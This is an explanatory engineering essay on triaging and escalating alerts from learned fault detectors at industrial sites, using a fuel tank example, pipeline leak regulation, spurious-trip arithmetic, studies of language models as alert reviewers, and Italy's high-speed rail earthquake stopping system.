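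Dismissing alerts without checking them also distorts the records engineers use for retraining. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are real, and analysts investigate 100 alerts and find seven real faults. If the software labels the other 900 as false, three real faults become examples of normal running, and the records show no missed faults. A better system has three labels: "fault found", "checked, no fault found" and "not checked". The site should also investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts. If all 300 alerts in a sample are harmless, fewer than 1% of dismissals are likely to hide a real fault.

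Suppression rules can hide the next real event. Langstrand and colleagues simulated a steam-line break during a reactor cooldown, which raised the number of alarms from 41 to 89. Their model correctly marked 46 of the new alarms as unexpected but marked one as expected because it had been normal earlier in the cooldown, so a screen that hid expected alarms would have hidden that one.

On the tank, engineers might silence alerts for ten minutes after a pump starts, because the flow is unsteady then. With 12 starts a day, the rule applies for only 8% of the day. But a pressure surge from the pump may break a pipe joint, so well over 8% of leaks could begin in those minutes. The rule should delay alerts instead of deleting them, apply only to small deviations, and expire unless someone renews it. Engineers should also replay old incidents and artificial faults with the rule switched on.

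### Language models as first reviewers

Several recent studies test whether a language model could do some of this checking. The evidence below comes from simulators and IT security, and none of these studies measures the model's errors on live alerts from a working plant.

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, summaries of 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulator and asked them whether each run was normal or had one of five faults. They were right 65% of the time on their own and 77% when they also saw a conventional diagnostic model's answer, but the diagnostic model alone was right 83% of the time. When it was right and a language model had been wrong, the language model kept its wrong answer in 140 of 295 cases. When the diagnostic model was wrong, the language models gave up a correct answer in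 only 15 of 99 cases. Telling them to weigh both sources reduced the number of correct answers they gave up from 15 to 6, but increased the number of wrong answers they kept from 140 to 161.

These averages may not predict how well either method would do on real alerts, because five-sixths of Kim's runs were faulty, whereas most alerts in a plant are false. The diagnostic model was 83% accurate, but it classified 14 of the 25 normal runs as faulty. At that rate, it would raise the chance that an alert is real only from 0.3% to about 0.5%. The language models often rejected those false alarms, so the combination could be the better filter. Kim's test would need many more normal runs to show which is better.

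A language model's first explanation can also be unreliable. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a reasoning model supervised a simulated chemical plant. Its first diagnosis was right in 10 of 39 episodes and its final diagnosis in 26, so a reviewer who accepts the first explanation will often have the wrong one. A scripted supervisor gave the right final diagnosis in only three episodes but avoided automatic shutdowns equally well, which suggests that a supervisor can sometimes respond safely without knowing the cause.

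Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, had language models look for faults in simulated heating and cooling data. At best, the small model GPT-4.1-nano had a recall of 0.99, a precision of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.73. These figures imply that about 72% of the hours were faulty and that the model also flagged roughly nine in ten normal hours, so flagging every hour would have scored almost the same.

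Closer evidence on dismissing alerts comes from IT security. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from real attacks, and let them search the logs. Five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. When their searches found no records for an attack alert, four of the five dismissed it at least 88% of the time, as if the lack of records showed that no attack had occurred. Letting an agent review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

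Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third makes the final decision, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The low miss rate may not carry over to other data, because two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts. Requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert is still sensible for a plant.

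Agents do better when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave GPT-5 the relevant network recording with each alert, and the model was right on 34 of 35 alerts in one dataset. Its only error was to dismiss one of the five real attacks. Dismissing every alert would have been 86% accurate. With only five attacks, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

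A physics model can also screen the data first. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), simple rules decide when to call the language model, and a filter removes physically impossible answers. This system raised no false alarms in a run of 1,400 time windows that included four attacks, while an isolation forest flagged 273 harmless windows. The system could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which would mean about six false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

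For now, a plant can better justify using a language model to gather permits, trends and past cases for a reviewer than letting it close alerts. Before giving the model more authority, the plant should run it in shadow mode and count the real faults it would have dismissed.

### Turning a recurring alert into an alarm

When people have confirmed the same kind of alert several times, the fault is no longer unforeseen. The best response is to remove the cause, for example by replacing a gauge that keeps sticking. If that isn't possible but an operator can do something useful in time, engineers can take the condition through rationalisation and make it an ordinary alarm. If the operator can't do anything useful in time, the condition should become a maintenance notice.

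They should work out the new alarm's threshold from the worst case rather than copy the detector's. On the tank, the detector raised its alert after 30 minutes, when the level and flow disagreed by 300 millimetres. That was early enough because the gauge had stuck at 14.0 metres. In the worst case, the gauge sticks just below 19.5 metres, so the high-level alarm never sounds and the real level reaches the overflow switch 30 minutes later. The operator needs 20 minutes to respond, so the new alarm has to sound within ten minutes, when the disagreement is 100 millimetres.

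| Field | New alarm |
|---|---|
| Cause | Stuck gauge, faulty flow meter, leak or open valve to another tank |
| Consequence | Possible spill, or overflow without a high-level alarm |
| Setpoint | Metered inflow exceeds the rise in level by 100 mm, clearing below 50 mm |
| Confirmation | Second level reading or hand measurement |
| Operator response | Close the inlet valve, then call a technician |
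| Time allowed | 20 minutes before the trip in the worst case |
| Priority | High |

The cause is still uncertain, but the operator doesn't need to know it, because closing the valve is a safe first step in every case. The gap between 100 and 50 millimetres, known as hysteresis, stops the alarm from switching on and off when readings hover near the limit. Vyas and Mercangöz gave each of the 22 alarms in their simulated plant a priority, a limit and hysteresis, and chose limits that leave a warning region before the protective limits.

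Engineers then run the rule on a year of recorded fillings. If ordinary flow-meter errors often exceed 100 millimetres, the alarm will sound too often, and raising the limit would leave the operator too little time. The site would then need a better flow meter or a second gauge.

*LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (2026) automates part of a similar process. Language models and experts label anomalies on plots, and the system turns the labels into explicit rules. In early rounds, the models gave inconsistent answers when a value rose moderately after a long run of zeros, so people set a fixed threshold for such cases. A plant could use this method to draft alarm rules, but its engineers would still have to specify each alarm's consequence, the response to it and the time allowed to respond.

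Once the new alarm is in service, the detector should stop sending a separate alert for the same condition, so that operators don't get two signals for one fault. It should keep recording the score and still raise an alert if the score rises when the alarm's condition is absent, or goes much higher than the known fault would cause.

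## Escalation to people and to automatic action

An alert that passes its checks still has to reach someone with the time and authority to act on it. At Marshall, the staff had a correct alarm and the authority to stop the line, but they restarted it anyway. An escalation ladder is a written plan meant to prevent this. It lists the steps, or rungs, between a log entry and a shutdown, with an owner and a deadline for each.

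The fuel tank's detector could have this ladder, in which each deadline runs from the moment the incident reaches that rung:

| Rung | Evidence required | Owner | Deadline | What the owner may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Score above the threshold | Detector engineer | Review within a week | Nothing |
| Analyst review | Mismatch lasts five minutes and no work permit explains it | Duty analyst | 15 minutes | Nothing, but may phone the control room |
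| Operator notice | Analyst can't show that the mismatch is harmless | Control-room operator | 10 minutes | Filling of this tank |
| Supervisor or specialist | Operator's second reading doesn't settle the question | Shift supervisor, with a technician | 20 minutes | Any transfer at the depot |
| Precautionary action | A real problem is likely enough to justify a pause, or a deadline has passed | Control-room operator | At once | Filling of this tank, until someone measures the level by hand |
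| Shutdown | A leak or overflow that staff have confirmed or think too likely to wait | Operator or supervisor, either one alone | At once | The whole depot |

Anyone should be able to raise an incident's escalation level, including by more than one level at a time, but lowering it should require a measurement. The supervisor can order a stop but can't forbid the operator from making one.

### How likely a problem must be before someone acts

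Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, and B the net benefit of acting when the problem is real, which is the loss avoided minus the cost of the action. If p is the probability that the problem is real, acting is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If B is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Acting on 1,000 alerts that each have a 0.3% chance of being real would gain 150C and lose 997C. If one independent check raises the chance to about 3%, acting on 1,000 such alerts would gain 1,500C and lose 970C. The operator should therefore check a 0.3% alert and act on a 3% one, even though about 32 actions on 3% alerts will be needless for each useful one.

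Different actions have different thresholds. With invented costs for the tank:

| Action | C | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the level by hand | $100 | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Pause filling for an hour | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% |
| Shut the depot for a day | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 17% |

An alert at 0.3% justifies sending a technician with a tape, and one at 3% justifies pausing filling, but neither justifies shutting the depot.

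B should include only what the action adds to existing protection. If the gauge is stuck, the independent switch will probably prevent an overflow anyway, so the main benefit of a pause is protection against a possible leak. Managers should set B and C in advance, because during an incident the cost of stopping is certain and immediate, while the accident is only a possibility.

The probability is harder to establish. The National Academies committee recommends that learned components report calibrated uncertainty, meaning that problems given a 3% chance turn out to be real 3% of the time. A site can calibrate its alerts against records of recurring faults, but it has no such records for unforeseen ones. If an estimate of 3% could really be anything from 1% to 10%, pausing the filling is worthwhile throughout that range and shutting the depot never is. Less disruptive actions are therefore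 safer choices when the probability is uncertain.

### Reversible actions and fast hazards

Some precautions also make the problem easier to diagnose. The committee gives the example of a self-driving car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which reduces the danger and gives its cameras a better view. At the tank, halving the inflow doubles the time before the fuel reaches the overflow switch. Pausing the inflow also simplifies the test for a leak, because any fall in the hand-measured level then means fuel is leaving the tank.

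The ladder has to fit into the time available:

time until harm > time spent on each rung + time for the action to take effect

The analyst, operator and supervisor have 45 minutes between them, and closing the valve takes perhaps five more. That is acceptable if the gauge sticks at 14.0 metres, when the fuel will take nine hours to reach the switch. If the gauge sticks just below 19.5 metres, the fuel will reach the switch in only 30 minutes, so the incident has to go straight to the operator.

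A leak leaves even less time. If the tank's base covers 1,000 square metres, a mismatch of 300 millimetres means 300 cubic metres of fuel are missing, and another 10 could escape every minute. Staff should start with the checks that take seconds, pause the filling if those raise the probability of a leak enough, and do the slower checks with the valve closed. When harm is seconds away, only an automatic action is fast enough to help.

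### When the deadline passes

Each incident needs a default outcome in case nobody resolves it by its deadline. Without one, the plant keeps running as if the alert were false. Enbridge's ten-minute rule had a sensible default, but staff could avoid it by giving an unchecked reason. On the tank, filling should pause at the deadline unless someone has a measurement showing that the mismatch is harmless.

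Deadlines also help with incidents that nobody has looked at. If the analyst doesn't answer in time, the software can pass the incident to a second person, although the same emergency may be keeping both busy.

The default should usually be the precautionary action rather than a full shutdown. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with a hospital ventilator, a better default is to switch to a backup and call more people. Defaults also interrupt normal work. If a depot's 40 tanks produce four alerts a day in total and staff leave 5% of them unresolved, the default will pause a filling about once every five days. The depot can measure this rate in shadow mode before it adopts the rule.

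Anyone on the shift should be able to trigger the default early. Only a supervisor who did not supply the harmless explanation should be able to postpone it, and only once, for a fixed time and with a written reason. American law has similar requirements for oil pipeline control rooms. *Control room management*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to define who may "direct or supersede the specific technical actions of controllers" and to keep documents showing that any departure from its procedures was necessary for safe operation.

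### Leak alarms on American pipelines

Pipeline companies already have written procedures for alarms that come from a calculation and have an uncertain cause. The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes two recommended practices, RP 1130 on leak-detection software and RP 1175 on the programme around it. API's *Updated Pipeline Standards Advance Effective Leak Detection* (2022) announced new editions of both.

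An earlier edition of the software standard, API's *Computational Pipeline Monitoring for Liquid Pipelines* (2002), divides alarms into data failures, unusual operating conditions and possible leaks. Ideally the software makes this distinction, but many systems produce only one kind of alarm, so the controller has to work out the cause. API advises staff to assume that every alarm has a cause, and to evaluate each one without assuming that it has the same cause as earlier ones.

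According to the vendor Atmos International's summary of RP 1175, *A Look Inside API Recommended Practice 1175 Part Four*, a clear and credible alarm may require an immediate shutdown. Other alarms, including those that coincide with a start-up or shutdown, allow time for analysis while staff prepare to shut down. The first alarm at Marshall came during a planned shutdown and would have qualified for that extra time, so this category needs a firm deadline. Pipeline Performance Group's *Leak Detection Alarms* (2019) attributes one excellent control-room response to a clear procedure that limited the time for analysis before a shutdown.

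Federal law adds duties that begin before anyone confirms a leak. An unexplained change in flow or pressure can count as notice of a potential rupture under the federal rule, whose wording the Louisiana Administrative Code repeats. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural manual for operations, maintenance, and emergencies* then requires the company to contact the local emergency services immediately. The company must also have written criteria for deciding whether the rupture is real.

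The emergency call is a good example of a first action that takes little effort. If Enbridge had made one after its first leak alarm, the dispatchers who took residents' calls about the smell that evening would have known which company to contact. The law also shows that a company can require action on a reading nobody can explain, and a learned detector's alert is usually such a reading.

On most new or entirely replaced pipelines at least six inches wide, companies must close the valves around a rupture within 30 minutes of identifying it. This deadline is weaker than it looks because the time between the first alarm and that identification doesn't count. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022) cites Marshall and a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, California, as reasons for the rule. At Marshall,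 Enbridge isolated the broken section as soon as it had confirmed the rupture, but that was about 18 hours late. At San Bruno, the gas company PG&E took 95 minutes to isolate the pipe, but state investigators found that it had confirmed the rupture only 21 minutes before finishing.

If the 30-minute limit is counted from confirmation, both companies would have met it. But PHMSA also writes that PG&E's monitoring systems had identified the San Bruno rupture before the 95-minute delay, and counted from then, PG&E would have missed the limit. Companies that install the new valves must have procedures for identifying ruptures "as soon as practicable", but the law doesn't specify a number of minutes. An escalation ladder for a learned detector should count time from the alert.

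PHMSA estimates that the valve rule costs $5.9 million a year and that the Marshall accident caused about $1 billion in damage. At those figures, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 170 years.

Companies must also review how well their alarms work. Every month they must identify safety-related instruments that have produced false alarms or had their alarms inhibited by staff. At least once a year they must check that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms. The older API standard also calls for a new test of the software every five years, which can involve drawing real oil from the line. Some tests can be unannounced so that they also test the controller. A plant could test its whole escalation ladder the same way, by injecting an artificial fault without telling the shift team.

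Good procedures can still decay. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *DOT mandates API document for leak detection*, the developers of Enbridge's leak-detection system agreed never to use the term "false alarm", because staff might then try to disprove an alarm instead of looking for its cause. But by 2010, the control room expected its analyst to call each alarm "valid" or "false".

### Spurious trips and the hazards of shutting down

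An automatic response removes the delay and the temptation to explain an alarm away, but it also acts on false signals, causing what are called spurious trips. Suppose a level switch trips spuriously once in ten years and fails on one real demand in a hundred. If designers install three such switches and require two to agree, the system fails on only about three demands in 10,000. If staff repair a faulty switch within eight hours, two independent false signals would coincide about once in 18,000 years, although a shared cause such as a lightning strike is much more likely to produce two at once.

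If a learned detector that raises three false alerts a day could shut down the plant by itself, it would cause about 10,000 times as many needless shutdowns as a single level switch. Requiring two out of three detectors to agree would not help much if they all use the same data.

Needless shutdowns can also be dangerous. API warns that closing valves automatically can cause excessive surge pressure, and recommends a careful study of the pipeline's hydraulics beforehand. When a valve stops a moving liquid suddenly, the pressure rises by roughly

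density × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed

For oil with a density of 850 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,100 metres per second and a flow of 1.5 metres per second, closing the valve raises the pressure by about 1.4 million pascals, or 14 bar, if it closes before the pressure wave can travel to the nearest pumping station and back. That takes 91 seconds if the station is 50 kilometres away. A valve that closes over several minutes produces a smaller surge but lets more oil escape.

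Plants also have to restart after every shutdown, and during a restart operators do more by hand and detection is less reliable. Suppose each shutdown and restart has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. Three needless shutdowns a day would cause an accident about every ten years on average, so the protection could do more harm than the fault it guards against. The cost C in the decision rule has to include this risk.

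### Limiting what a detector can command

Engineers can reduce the risk by placing simple logic between the learned component and the equipment. The learned component can only send requests, and the logic passes on those that meet fixed conditions. This is a form of runtime assurance. The Simplex architecture is a well-known version for controllers. A complex controller runs the machine until the machine approaches a safety boundary, and a simple, verified controller then takes over while it can still bring the machine back to safety.

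On the tank, the detector could be allowed to request a 30-minute pause in filling and nothing else. The layer would close the valve slowly, allow one such pause per 12-hour shift and let the operator cancel it. Its inputs are the request (present or absent), the valve (open, moving or closed), whether the shift has used its pause, and whether the operator has cancelled. These give 24 combinations, so an engineer can test them all. Even a badly broken detector could then stop filling for no more than an hour a day. The layer limits the harm from false alerts but does not protect against faults the detector misses.

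The most important restriction is that a detector may add protection but must not block or delay an existing trip. Suppose the tank's overflow trip fails on one demand in a hundred, and the detector independently catches nine overflows in ten:

| Arrangement | Share of overflows that neither stops |
|---|---|
| Trip alone | 1% |
| Either one can close the valve | 0.1% |
| Both must agree | 10.9% |

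Requiring agreement would get rid of most spurious trips, which may tempt operators of a plant that has many of them, but it would make the protection about eleven times less reliable against a danger the trip already handles well. For the same reason, the detector should not be able to reset a trip, raise its limit or reopen a valve the trip has closed.

Adding protection can cause harm. For example, a detector that cuts power to a pump could disable the cooling that a trip depends on, so engineers have to check that every permitted action leaves the existing trips working.

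### Automatic train stopping in Italy

The Rome-Naples high-speed railway has a system that automatically stops trains when an earthquake threatens the line. *Attivato sulla AV Roma-Napoli il primo sistema di allarme sismico in Italia* (Campione, 2025) reports that it entered service on 3 May 2025. The OECD incident database entry *AI-Powered Seismic Early Warning System Protects Rome-Naples High-Speed Rail* calls the system "AI-driven" in text marked as AI-generated. If that were correct, the railway would be a precedent for letting a learned detector act without human intervention.

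But the system's trigger is fixed, as Colombelli, Zollo and colleagues (2026) explain in *The first Earthquake Early Warning System for the high-speed railway in Italy*. Twenty stations along the line detect P waves, the fast, weaker waves that arrive before the strongest shaking. From the size P of the first waves, the software predicts the peak ground acceleration (PGA):

log PGA = a + b log P

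The researchers fitted a and b to records of past Italian earthquakes. In the trial, the software declared an alert when the predicted acceleration exceeded 10% of gravity at one station and 5% at the two neighbouring stations. It could also use the measured acceleration if that crossed the limit first.

The system also has to distinguish earthquakes from trains, which shake the ground hundreds of times a day. It uses a weighted sum of three signal features, with weights that the researchers fitted for each station. They considered machine learning but knew of no established method for detecting P waves along railway lines, and the system has to decide from about a second of data.

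Some of the numbers therefore come from data, but engineers chose the danger, the limit and the response in advance. In the terms used here, the system is a trip, so it can't show whether an open-ended detector is safe to connect to the brakes.

It does show why some hazards need an automatic response. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so they could cover the whole 200-kilometre line in the minute a person might take to review an alert. A train travelling at 300 kilometres per hour and decelerating at 0.7 m/s² also needs about two minutes and 5 kilometres to stop. Colombelli and colleagues therefore see keeping trains out of the affected section as one of the main benefits, along with slowing those already inside it.

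The researchers tested the system by replaying 56 past earthquakes. The first alert came within 3 to 10 seconds of the first detection. For earthquakes strong enough to matter, 65% to 85% of the predictions at individual stations were correct at the first alert, rising to 80% to 93% five seconds later. During the live trial, from March 2020 to January 2022, nine small earthquakes occurred near the line, and the system correctly issued no alerts for them. No strong earthquake occurred, so the trial could not show whether the system would stop trains when it should.

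They also found that requiring 75% or 90% confidence that the shaking would exceed the limit, rather than 50%, delayed the first alert without making the predictions much better. Under the cost rule, a 50% threshold makes sense only if a needless stop costs as much as a justified one saves. A derailment would cost far more than a delayed train, so the railway could probably justify acting at a lower probability. However, the acceleration limit may already include some of that caution if 10% of gravity is well below the level that would derail a train.

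The automatic stop covers only the section where the software predicts strong shaking, plus a margin at each end. Nobody can cancel it while the ground is shaking, and normal traffic resumes only after an inspection. Stops on sections of about 10 kilometres should be necessary once every 10 to 15 years. One false stop a year would therefore mean at least ten false stops for every necessary one. Automatic stopping would still be worthwhile at that rate if B were 50 times C.

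Slower decisions can follow the same principle of keeping a line closed until an inspection shows that it is safe. After a magnitude 4.0 earthquake near Naples in July 2025, the railway suspended traffic around the city as a precaution and restarted it after technicians had checked the lines, according to Ferrovie.it (2025).

### Should a learned detector act on its own?

The best argument for keeping detectors advisory is that the right action depends on the cause, which an open-ended detector can't identify. A person can look at a work permit, ring the sending terminal or notice that a colleague is testing the gauge. Engineers also can't measure how often the detector will miss unforeseen faults or give a reliable probability for its alerts, so they can't calculate whether acting automatically would do more good than harm. Under the 2002 API standard, leak-detection software was likewise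 not intended to replace human judgement in shutting down a pipeline. Enbridge also decided from the start not to let its software shut down pipelines automatically.

But people also miss real problems. If a detector catches 90% of faults and staff respond correctly to 70% of its true alerts, only 63% of faults get the right response, not counting any that staff or other alarms catch separately. And sometimes the right action is the same whatever the cause, as with closing the tank's inlet valve.

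The argument for letting detectors act automatically is strongest when harm comes faster than a person can respond, or when false alerts have led people to stop responding. A short pause causes little disruption, and software applies the same rule at any hour, regardless of which explanation the most confident person present prefers.

The Italian railway example weakens the speed argument for automatic action. The railway's engineers knew which fast hazard to guard against, so they could write a fixed trigger for it. For an unforeseen fault, nobody knows in advance how fast it will develop or whether stopping will help. Frequent needless pauses could also lead staff to disable the detector, and the site would lose its warnings too.

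These arguments support letting a detector trigger only actions that are cheap, reversible and safe under every plausible explanation of the alert. Even for such actions, an alert with a 0.3% chance of being real falls short of the 1% threshold for pausing the tank. The detector could still start a pause if a second gauge, read automatically, independently supported the alert and raised that chance to about 3%. Of 1,000 alerts, which take about 11 months at three a day, about 90 false ones and 2.7 real ones would pass this check. At the costs assumed earlier, the needless pauses would cost about $180,000 and the useful ones would save about $540,000.

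The depot should first run this arrangement in shadow mode, recording each pause the software would have made and what staff found at the tank. If the second gauge often repeats the detector's false alerts, the 3% estimate is too high and the detector should stay advisory. Only the operator or the fixed trips should be able to shut down the whole depot.
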